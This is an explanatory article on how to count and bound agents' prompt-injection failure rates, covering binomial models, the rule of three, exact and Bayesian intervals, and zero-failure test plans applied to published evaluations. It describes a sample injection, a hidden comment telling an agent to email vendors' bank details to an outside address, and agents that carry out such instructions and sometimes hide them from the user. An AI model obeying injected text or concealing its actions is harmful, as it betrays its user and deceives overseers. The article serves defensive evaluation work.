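# How many trials show that an agent reliably resists injected instructions

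## What is being counted when an agent is tested for prompt injection

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools. For example, the model opens a file or web page, reads the result and chooses the next step, and it continues this way until it judges the task done. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

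An agent's model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page it has just opened as a single stretch of text, and nothing in the architecture marks which parts have authority. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker with no access to the conversation hides an instruction in content the agent will read, such as an email or a tool result, to make the agent act against its user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as a new case of an old security problem in which systems fail to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data.

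Good agents ignore most injected instructions. But an agent may ignore an instruction today and obey the same one tomorrow with nothing changed, so testers repeat the test and count the results. The meaning of the count depends on what they include in it.

### One run, from setup to grade

Shaw (2026) gives an example in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*. A user asks an agent to open a vendor checklist and confirm that each vendor exists in the company database. The checklist contains a comment that a human reader would not see. According to the comment, the compliance department has changed the workflow, and the agent should now pull the vendors' names and bank accounts and email them to an outside address.

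To test an agent on this, the tester builds an environment with a file system holding the checklist, a database with a vendor table, and an email tool. The tester puts the comment in the checklist, records its location, and defines in advance what will count as a successful attack, here an email actually sent to the attacker's domain. The agent then gets the user's request and works alone. It reads the checklist, including the comment, queries the database as the user's task requires, and either sends the email or doesn't. Afterwards a grader (a program, a model or a person) checks the log of tool calls against the tester's definition.

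Tests for prompt injection count *runs*, or trials. A run is one complete execution of the agent on one scenario, graded pass or fail. A *scenario* is a fixed combination of user task, environment and injected instruction. A run is a *failure* if the agent carries out the injected instruction, and every other valid run is a pass. Many papers call the agent's measured failure rate the "attack success rate". The basic design dates back at least to *AgentDojo* (2024), a test framework from ETH Zurich that pairs every user task with every attacker's task and grades both by checking the state of a simulated environment.

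Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always evaluates the model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model text and executes its tool calls. The same model in a different harness is a different agent and can have a different failure rate.

An agent that never opens the checklist containing the injected instruction hasn't resisted it, so the run isn't a valid test of resistance. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) labels such runs inconclusive, unless the agent avoided the content and warned the user about it, which counts as a defence. Shaw audited one benchmark in which 39 of 43 injected instructions never reached the agent, yet each still counted as an attack trial. The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever it used it for. Since the honest task often needs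 that tool too, agents that did their job properly were counted as compromised. On 258 recorded runs, this rule gave a failure rate of 21.7%, while checking the actual arguments of the calls gave 1.2%. Counting instructions that never reached the agent makes it look safer than it is, while counting every use of the tool makes it look less safe, and neither error is obvious from the failure rate alone.

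Testers can disagree about what counts as a failure even when the grader makes no mistakes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition with 41 scenarios. In 32 of them, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also kept it out of its final reply to the user. An agent that emailed the bank details and then admitted it would have passed under that rule, but it fails under the definition used here.

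### Why the same scenario can go both ways

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software then adds that token to the text, which changes the probabilities for everything after it. In an agent, small differences compound, because a slightly different sentence can lead to a different tool call, which returns different content.

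*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents' results vary between runs of the same task. Agents ran ten times on each of 500 bug-fixing tasks under twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five, so it had mixed results on more than a third of the tasks. The variation remained even when the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, was set to zero. The tasks were bug fixes, not injections, but the mechanism is the same, and there is no reason to expect an agent to respond more consistently to a hidden comment than to a bug.

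### A run as a coin toss

The usual way to model this is to give each scenario $i$ its own failure probability $p_i$ and to treat every run as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "failure" with that probability. In $n$ runs of the scenario, the chance of exactly $x$ failures is then binomial:

$$P(x \text{ failures}) = \binom{n}{x}\, p_i^{\,x}\,(1-p_i)^{\,n-x}$$

The most important case here is $x = 0$, where the formula reduces to $(1-p_i)^n$. An agent that fails a scenario 5% of the time still has a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of completing ten runs without a failure. Ten clean runs are therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable on that scenario.

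The model rests on four assumptions. First, every run of the scenario must have the same rate $p_i$, so the tester has to reset the environment each time, and nobody may reword the injection after seeing how the agent responded. Second, the runs must be independent, so that, given $p_i$, the result of one does not help predict the next. Third, the grader must score each run correctly. Fourth, the agent's model, its harness and any safeguards must stay the same throughout the test, and also afterwards if the result is meant to describe the product people are using. Vendors routinely break this last assumption by shipping updates.

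When testers pool runs from different scenarios, the runs may not be independent, because runs of the same scenario resemble each other more than runs of different scenarios do. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), a study of web attacks carried out through agents, reports success per attempt but says it does not treat the attempts as independent samples of vulnerabilities.

### Three rates under one name

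Testers use "attack success rate" for at least three quantities. The first is $p_i$, the rate on a single scenario. The second is the average of the $p_i$ over all scenarios in the test. The third is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts on a scenario succeeds, which is $1-(1-p_i)^k$. Testers often average this over scenarios as well.

Suppose a test has ten scenarios. Agent A fails half the time on one of them and never on the other nine. Agent B fails 5% of the time on each of the ten.

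| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the worst scenario | 50% | 5% |
| Average failure rate over scenarios | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one failure in ten runs of a scenario, averaged over scenarios | 10% | 40% |

The two agents have the same average but need different repairs. Agent A has one weakness, and an attacker who finds it succeeds within ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Agent B has no particular weakness but is slightly unreliable in every scenario. It's also a mistake to put the average into the formula for $k$ attempts. For agent A, that gives $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, which is four times the correct average for ten attempts and less than half the risk in the scenario with the weakness.

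A smaller problem with pooling is that the total number of failures is not exactly binomial when scenarios have different failure rates. With ten runs per scenario, agent A has a chance of $0.5^{10}$, about 0.1%, of finishing all 100 runs without a failure, while a binomial with a 5% rate gives 0.6%. When rates differ, the binomial always overestimates the chance of seeing no failures, so using it is cautious as long as the claim is only about these ten scenarios.

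The difference between the rates is large in real data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 gives results for an automated attacker that made 200 attempts on each scenario. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding environments and 0.54% in environments where the model operates a graphical interface. By that measure the two settings are equally safe. But the coding successes came from 13 of 40 scenarios, and the graphical ones all came from 1 of 14. That works out to about 15 successes in 200 attempts on a single scenario, a rate of 7.5%. (The attacker was a tool that searches for attacks that work, so a "scenario" in those tests need not hold the injected text fixed.)

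CAISI found the same unevenness in early 2025 with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five attack tasks, the average attack success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The rate reached only 80% because some attacks kept failing when CAISI repeated them.

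An average also depends on its weights. Dziemian and colleagues divided successful attacks by total attempts and got rates from 0.5% to 8.5% for 13 models, but participants chose which scenarios to attack, so the scenarios they chose more often count for more. An average may also describe only the scenarios in the test, or it may estimate the result across all similar scenarios, including ones nobody wrote. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy, which has wider uncertainty.

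### No successes in 720 attempts

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode the user no longer approves each action. Instead, probes scan tool outputs for injected instructions, and a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks any that look destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change partly with an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs.

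Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. The attacks had been tuned to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the reported results. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

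The firm tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on the same scenarios in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In Auto-review mode 5.83% of attacks succeeded, and in Full Access mode 19.03% did. On 720 runs, those percentages come to 42 and 137 successful attacks. The 42 could come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42 without changing the percentage.

These failures make it less likely that the zero came from a broken test. Anthropic's engineers warn elsewhere that when an agent scores 0% over many trials, the usual cause is a broken task, and a score of 0% for the attacker deserves the same suspicion. But both products were tested with the same scenarios and browser integration, and the failures show that attacks could succeed under those conditions.

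The zero is much less informative about auto mode itself. With Claude Code's permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average, which fits 2 failures in 2,160 runs if the average covers the same three models. Even without safeguards, a model with that failure rate would complete 720 independent runs without a failure about half the time, and all three models would do so about one time in seven. The system card reports a better test of auto mode, which Anthropic ran in-house on 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. Claude Opus 5 with thinking failed close to 50 of those attempts (3.70%) without safeguards and none with auto mode on.

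Anthropic attaches several caveats to the Trajectory Labs result. It holds for Claude Code v2.1.205 and Codex v0.144.5, and OpenAI had already released a newer Auto-review that could change the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at "max" reasoning effort and the Claude models at "high". Both products used a browser integration that Trajectory Labs wrote, so the test did not cover the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic also says that auto mode relies on classifiers and "does not eliminate risk", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

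Willison (2026) responded the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asking for "more independent confirmation" and doubting that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following a software package's instructions to install a second, malicious package. Before the end of the month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported an attack that got past auto mode. Willison (2026) described the attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

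Passing all 720 runs does not show that the agent's failure rate is zero, even on the 72 scenarios tested. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs would also pass all 720 quite often. The result can only set a probable upper limit on the failure rate.

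## Upper bounds on the failure rate from a fixed number of runs

If runs are independent, an agent with failure rate $p$ completes $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Over 720 runs, that probability is 49% for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1%, 2.7% at a rate of 0.5%, and 0.07% at a rate of 1%. A clean result therefore fits a rate of 0.1% comfortably and a rate of 1% hardly at all. To get an upper bound, the tester has to decide where the fit becomes too poor, and by convention that point is 5%:

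$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Any rate above $p_U$ would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. For $n = 720$ the bound is 0.415%, or about one run in 240. The calculation assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. The bound applies only to the average rate over the 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs used. For similar scenarios in general, 0.415% is too low, because ten runs of one scenario give less information than one run each of ten scenarios.

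The three Claude models had no failures in a combined 2,160 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.139% on the average of their failure rates. One of them could still have a rate of 0.415% if the other two never failed.

### The rule of three

Taking logarithms turns the equation into $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

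If an agent has no failures in n runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. This slightly overestimates the exact bound, giving 6% instead of 5.82% at 50 runs and 0.417% instead of 0.415% at 720. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The rule comes from medicine. Louis published it in 1981, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it widely known in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, which discussed cases such as a surgeon with a perfect record. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended that doctors use it when they read of a complication rate of zero in a sample of more than 30 patients.

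When some runs do fail, the same reasoning applies to the chance of seeing $x$ failures or fewer. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p_U^{\,k} (1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

This has no simple solution for $x$ above zero, but any statistics package will solve it. The table gives the one-sided 95% bounds.

| Failures | 50 runs | 300 runs | 1,000 runs | 3,000 runs |
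|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.82% | 0.99% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 9.14% | 1.57% | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 12.06% | 2.08% | 0.63% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 19.88% | 3.47% | 1.05% | 0.35% |

A single failure raises the upper bound by a little under 60% compared with no failures, so the tester needs about 60% more runs to reach the same bound. Five failures in 3,000 runs give a tighter upper bound (0.35%) than no failures in 720 runs (0.42%).

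### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the method, not this particular agent. If every tester computed bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true failure rate of the agent tested, whatever that rate was.

This does not mean that this agent's rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.415%. Suppose a company builds 20 agents, each with a failure rate of 0.42%, and runs each one 720 times. On average, about one of the 20 will have no failures, and the bound of 0.415% will be wrong for that agent. If the company publishes only that result, readers see only the wrong bound, even though the method worked as designed.

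An upper bound on the failure rate is the right figure for ruling out high rates, but it can mislead when somebody uses it as an estimate in a further calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example from Smith's own family. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% on the test's false-positive rate. Bayes' rule gives a 1.8% chance that the baby was ill if that bound is used as the false-positive rate, and a 5.3% chance if the family's best estimate of the rate, 0.007%, is used instead. The supposedly conservative bound made the illness look about a third as likely as the best estimate did.

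### Why the textbook interval collapses

Most people learn a different formula, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. With $\hat p$ for the observed share of failures, it is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

When no run fails, $\hat p$ is zero, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, ten clean runs would prove that the agent never fails. The spread of the results depends on the true failure rate, which is unknown, so the formula uses the estimate instead. An estimate of zero then implies no spread. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed runs to see how much their average varies, fails in the same way, since every resample of 720 passes is 720 passes. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the usual approximations fail when no adverse event occurs, and that clinical studies seldom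 report an interval in that case.

People who evaluate language models still disagree about the formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it as the standard way to put error bars on a model's score. It rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed, and Miller considers this approximation good enough for any test with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, disagree about small tests. They simulated tens of thousands of evaluations with known success rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula works with thousands of questions, but they decline to say how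 many are enough.

Whether Miller's formula works for an injection test depends on how many failures the tester can expect, not on the number of runs. If an agent's true failure rate is 0.1%, a test of 720 runs, which is large by most standards, has a 49% chance of recording no failures. The formula then gives an interval of zero width, so a nominal 95% interval misses the true rate about half the time. The formula works well for OpenAI's Codex in Auto-review mode, which failed 42 times. If the runs are treated as independent, it gives a range of 4.1% to 7.5%, close to the 4.3% to 7.8% given by Wilson's method, a better one described below. Miller's formula is therefore adequate for one product in the Trajectory Labs evaluation but gives no useful interval for the other. Miller's own worked examples have scores between 63% and 92%, where this problem doesn't arise.

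### Intervals that work at zero

Clopper and Pearson (1934) generalised the exact calculation used for the table above. Their two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so for 0 failures in 720 its upper limit solves $(1-p)^{720} = 0.025$, which gives 0.511%. The one-sided version allows the whole 5% at the upper end and gives 0.415%. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and cannot exceed the true rate, so the two-sided interval is equivalent to a one-sided 97.5% upper bound. Papers often report the two-sided limit without saying so, which by itself makes their upper limits about 23% higher.

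Wilson (1927) kept the normal approximation but repaired its measure of noise. A candidate rate $p$ belongs in the interval if the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, and the standard error comes from $p$ itself:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0$ this reduces to $p \le 3.84/(n + 3.84)$, or 0.531% for 720 runs.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses the tester's beliefs about the failure rate before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution because it is simple to update. A Beta$(a, b)$ prior counts as $a$ failures and $b$ passes already seen, and after $x$ failures in $n$ runs it becomes Beta$(a + x,\ b + n - x)$. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, 720 clean runs give Beta(1, 721), whose 95th percentile is 0.415%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another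 standard choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge, gives 0.266%. These are credible limits, so a tester who accepts the prior can say that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

| Method, for 0 failures in 720 runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Textbook formula, two-sided 95% | 0% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson), one-sided 95% | 0.415% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson), two-sided 95% | 0.511% |
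| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 0.531% |
| Uniform prior, 95th percentile | 0.415% |
| Jeffreys prior, 95th percentile | 0.266% |

If other people are going to rely on the bound, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method is the better choice because its error rate never exceeds the stated one. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper-Pearson, which is usually wider than necessary. Their advice is sensible for describing a failure rate somewhere in the middle, but less suitable for a safety claim. The one-sided Wilson bound for 720 clean runs is 0.374%, and an agent with exactly that failure rate would get through 720 runs without a failure 6.7% of the time, not 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also asks for the exact interval in a proposed reporting template.

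### How much the prior matters

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both supposed to be neutral, but the Jeffreys prior gives a limit 36% lower. With no failures in $n$ runs, the limits are roughly $3.0/n$ and $1.9/n$, so more testing doesn't change their ratio. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors that look neutral can give much lower limits. As $a$ and $b$ shrink together towards zero, the limit after a test with no failures also approaches zero. They also point out that every symmetrical prior of this kind puts half its weight on rates above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a rare event.

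Their remedy is a prior that contains real information. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which radiologists switch to a new contrast agent (a substance injected before a scan) and none of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might reasonably expect a similar rate from the new one. With a prior built around that figure, the 95% limit is 0.11%, a sixteenfold drop that comes mostly from the prior.

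A vendor could do the same for an agent. If it treated its experience with earlier models as worth one failure and 999 passes, the 720 clean runs would give a limit of 0.17%. This may suit the vendor's own decisions, since it knows its history and bears some of the consequences of being wrong. A customer has no reason to accept the vendor's prior. Published results are more useful if they give the raw counts and the exact bound, so that readers can apply their own priors.

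### How injection papers report their zeros

Some recent papers on prompt injection give confidence intervals. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions, and computed two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals for their main results. SecAlign, an older training method they used as a baseline, had no failures on 949 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.39%. It also had none on 1,054 attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, for an upper limit of 0.35%. The new method had no failures on the 84 attacks in WASP, a test of web browsing, but with so few attacks the upper limit is 4.30%. The model without any defence failed on only 2.4% of the WASP attacks, so the new method's zero failures there don't establish that the defence helped.

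The interval for AgentDojo is calculated correctly but is weak evidence of resistance. The SecAlign model completed only 6.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks when no attack was present, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. Its training taught it to ignore the last instruction it received, which was often the user's, and it then returned nothing. An agent that does no work will rarely carry out an attacker's instructions either. No interval can correct for this, because the formula counts a run as a pass whether the agent resisted the attack or simply did nothing.

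In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small language model, AutoInject, by reinforcement learning to write injections, and they report Wilson intervals throughout. Five of six standard attack templates never succeeded on 32 tasks against a Meta-SecAlign model, which gives each an upper limit of 10.72% on its success rate. Two templates never succeeded on 144 banking tasks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for an upper limit of 2.60%. AutoInject succeeded on 7 of the 32 Meta-SecAlign tasks, or 21.88%, about twice the templates' upper limit. The templates' intervals are still valid, but they cover only the chance variation in tests of those templates.

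The gap can be much larger. Against Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model, 1.9% of the fixed AgentDojo attacks succeeded, with an interval of 1.13% to 2.98%. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 78.8% attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo when an attacker could revise the injection and try 800 times per task.

Both papers that report intervals also show why counts are better than percentages. *Meta-SecAlign* reconstructs its number of failures by multiplying the rounded percentage by the sample size. *Learning to Inject* reports success rates of 1.16% and 1.05% for two templates on what it gives as 144 tasks, but neither rate corresponds to a whole number of tasks. The interval reported for both is the one for 2 successes in 144, a rate of 1.39%.

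### Why comparing two agents takes more runs

The contrast agent's clean record in 167 patients does not show that it is safer than the old one, because the upper bound of 1.8% is twelve times the old agent's known risk. The Trajectory Labs result is weak evidence for auto mode for the same reason, since the three Claude models apparently failed only 2 of 2,160 runs even without permission checks. If auto mode made no difference, both failures would still have occurred in the runs without checks one time in four. The result is some evidence, though hardly proof, that auto mode lowers the failure rate. With uniform priors, the probability that it does is about 87%.

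To plan a comparison, a tester chooses the difference worth detecting, the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and the *power*, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For two agents with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs needed for each is about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80% power. Kaur works this out for a fall from 1% to 0.5% and gets 3,679 runs per agent, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. That makes at least 7,358 runs in all. Showing that one agent's rate is below 1% takes only 299 runs, if none of them fails.

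Part of the difference is that 299 is a best case, which assumes no failures. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would fail at least once in 299 runs more than three times out of four. The larger part comes from noise. In 720 runs each, the two agents would fail about 7 times and 4 times on average, but chance alone moves these counts by two or three. A test of that size would detect the halving a little under 30% of the time. With 3,679 runs each, the expected counts are 37 and 18, and chance is much less likely to hide the gap. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, demonstrating a smaller improvement takes many more runs. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.9% would take about 116,000 runs per agent.

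### Testing both agents on the same scenarios

Running both agents on the same scenarios can reduce the number of scenarios needed to compare them. Some injections are more effective than others against almost any agent, and this variation cancels when the tester compares the agents scenario by scenario. Miller gives the variance of the difference as the sum of the two agents' variances minus twice their covariance. If the two agents' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance and therefore the number of scenarios needed. Pairing doesn't reduce the variance if the agents have unrelated weaknesses.

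McNemar's test is the standard paired test for pass-or-fail results. It uses only the scenarios where one agent failed and the other passed. If the agents are equally reliable, each is equally likely to be the one that failed in any of these scenarios. The tester then calculates how often a fair coin, flipped once for each of these scenarios, would give a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

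*Learning to Inject* applies McNemar's test in the same way to two attacks on the same agent. On the banking tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoInject succeeded 12.59% of the time (Wilson interval 8.06% to 18.89%) and the best template 5.69% (2.84% to 10.58%). Although the intervals overlap, the test on the paired tasks gives a p-value of 0.031, meaning that a split at least this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time if the attacks were equally good.

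Claude Code and Codex also faced the same 72 scenarios. If a scenario counts as failed when any of its ten runs failed, Claude Code in auto mode failed none and Codex in Auto-review mode failed between five and 42. Codex therefore did worse on every scenario where the two differed. If the products were equally reliable, the chance of this would be $0.5^5$, or 3.1%, with five such scenarios, and about one in four trillion with 42. Both chances double, the first to 6.3%, if the tester would have been equally interested in the opposite result.

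## Zero-failure test plans and what passing one shows

An upper bound comes from a finished test. A tester can also work in the other direction, by choosing the bound first and calculating how many clean runs would establish it. Reliability engineers call this a zero-failure plan. The tester picks a tolerable failure rate $p$ and a confidence $C$, and then needs enough runs that an agent with failure rate $p$ would complete them all without a failure with a probability of at most $1-C$:

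$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The tester rounds $n$ up, makes exactly that many runs, and accepts the agent only if none of them fails.

| Tolerable failure rate | Runs at 90% confidence | Runs at 95% | Runs at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more runs, while dividing the tolerable failure rate by ten takes ten times as many.

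The 720 clean runs in the Trajectory Labs test would pass a plan for a 0.5% failure limit, which needs 598, but they are far short of the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. The 1,290 clean browser attempts in Anthropic's own test of auto mode are also far short of 2,995. An agent that fails on average once in 500 runs would complete 1,290 without a failure about 8% of the time. Kaur checked eight widely used safety benchmarks of other kinds against these sample sizes and found seven large enough for a 1% limit. The largest had 2,100 prompts, too few for 0.1%.

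### Who passes and who fails

Under any plan of this kind, the tester may accept an agent that fails more often than the tolerable rate, or reject one that fails less often. Engineers call the first risk the consumer's risk and the second the producer's risk. An operating characteristic curve shows both by plotting the chance of passing against the true failure rate. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, a guide from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, recommends these curves for deciding how much testing to pay for.

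For a zero-failure plan, the curve is $(1-p)^n$. In the 299-run plan, an agent at the 1% failure limit passes 5% of the time, as intended. An agent with half that failure rate passes only 22% of the time, and one that fails 0.1% of the time passes only 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a failure rate of about 0.017%, or 1/58 of the limit.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives a success rate of 0.5% for browser attacks with safeguards and extended thinking on. If 0.5% is the true rate, the agent meets a 1% limit but would still fail the 299-run plan nearly four times out of five.

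When a plan allows no failures, adding runs makes a good agent more likely to fail the test, since each run is another chance to fail. A longer test that allows one or two failures can correct for this. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs, and one that allows two needs 628.

| True failure rate | Passes 299 runs, no failures | Passes 473 runs, at most one failure | Passes 628 runs, at most two failures |
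|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |

All three plans are equally likely to reject an agent with a 1% failure rate. But the chance of wrongly rejecting an agent with a 0.1% failure rate falls from 26% to 8% and then to 3%, with the last plan requiring roughly twice as many runs as the first. The zero-failure plan remains popular because it is the shortest. *Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, a chapter of a reliability-engineering textbook, gives speed and cost as its advantages and lists among its drawbacks that a single failure can make the demonstration fail.

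The tester has to choose between these plans before the first run. If a tester starts the 299-run plan, sees one failure and then switches to the 473-run plan, an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### After a failure

A vendor whose agent fails the test can simply run it again. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing each time, so it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, and it will eventually pass if the vendor keeps trying. A pass is therefore very weak evidence of reliability if the vendor doesn't report the number of earlier attempts.

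Usually, though, the vendor changes something first, perhaps by retraining a classifier or adding a warning to the model's instructions. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) studied this situation for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies, which takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed in one of these tests, the engineers would have to repair the fault, because the regulator would not license software with a known fault, however rarely it caused a failure. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and require another 4,603 tests without a failure. This looked cautious because it gave no credit for earlier successes.

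Littlewood and Wright point out that restarting the count after a repair also discards the evidence from the failure. A failure on the tenth demand suggests that the software is poor, perhaps because its developers are, and the same developers produce the repaired version. They propose counting all demands since testing began and calculating the total required from the number of failures so far. They do this for two versions of the requirement. The first is 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The second is a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed, with 46 chosen so that both versions begin with the same failure-free test. The totals come from a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which for the failure-rate version gives one demand fewer than the classical calculation.

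| Failures so far | Total demands, for a failure rate below 0.1% | Total demands, for 46 successes to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the failure-rate version, software that fails on the first demand needs 6,634 clean demands after the repair, and software that fails on demand 1,000 needs 5,635. Software that fails on the last demand of the original test needs only 2,033, so a late failure makes the retest shorter than the original. When the requirement is about future demands, every retest is longer than the original, whenever the failure happened. The chance of a failure in the near future depends on the average of the rates still considered possible, and after one failure that average is about twice what it would be after none, so the total number of demands has to double. Littlewood and Wright prefer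 the future-demands version because it always counts a failure against the software, and because the people who rely on a system want to know how it will perform rather than where a bound on its failure rate lies.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose an agent fails run 100 of the 299-run plan and the vendor fixes the problem. The failure-rate version then requires another 373 clean runs, to reach the total of 473. The version about future runs requires about 500.

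Both versions assume that the repair doesn't change the failure rate. This is pessimistic if the repair works but optimistic if it introduces a new fault, a case for which Littlewood and Wright admit they have no model. New faults are a greater concern with agents, because adding a sentence to an agent's instructions can change its behavior in every scenario, including those it had already passed. The rule also gives a bad system extra chances to pass. If repairs achieve nothing, software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing the original test but a 2.4% chance of passing one of the first four tests under the failure-rate version.

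Injection testers often finish all the runs of one scenario before starting the next, as Littlewood and Wright's operator planned to do with its simulated emergencies. The first failure in this batched order may not be the first in a random order, so the tester cannot stop there and calculate the next test from that point. Instead, the tester has to complete the whole planned test and use only the totals.

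### Limits on very low rates

If an agent product encounters a million injected instructions a year, a failure rate of 0.01% means 100 successful attacks. To show a much lower rate by testing, the vendor would need hundreds of thousands or even millions of runs without a failure.

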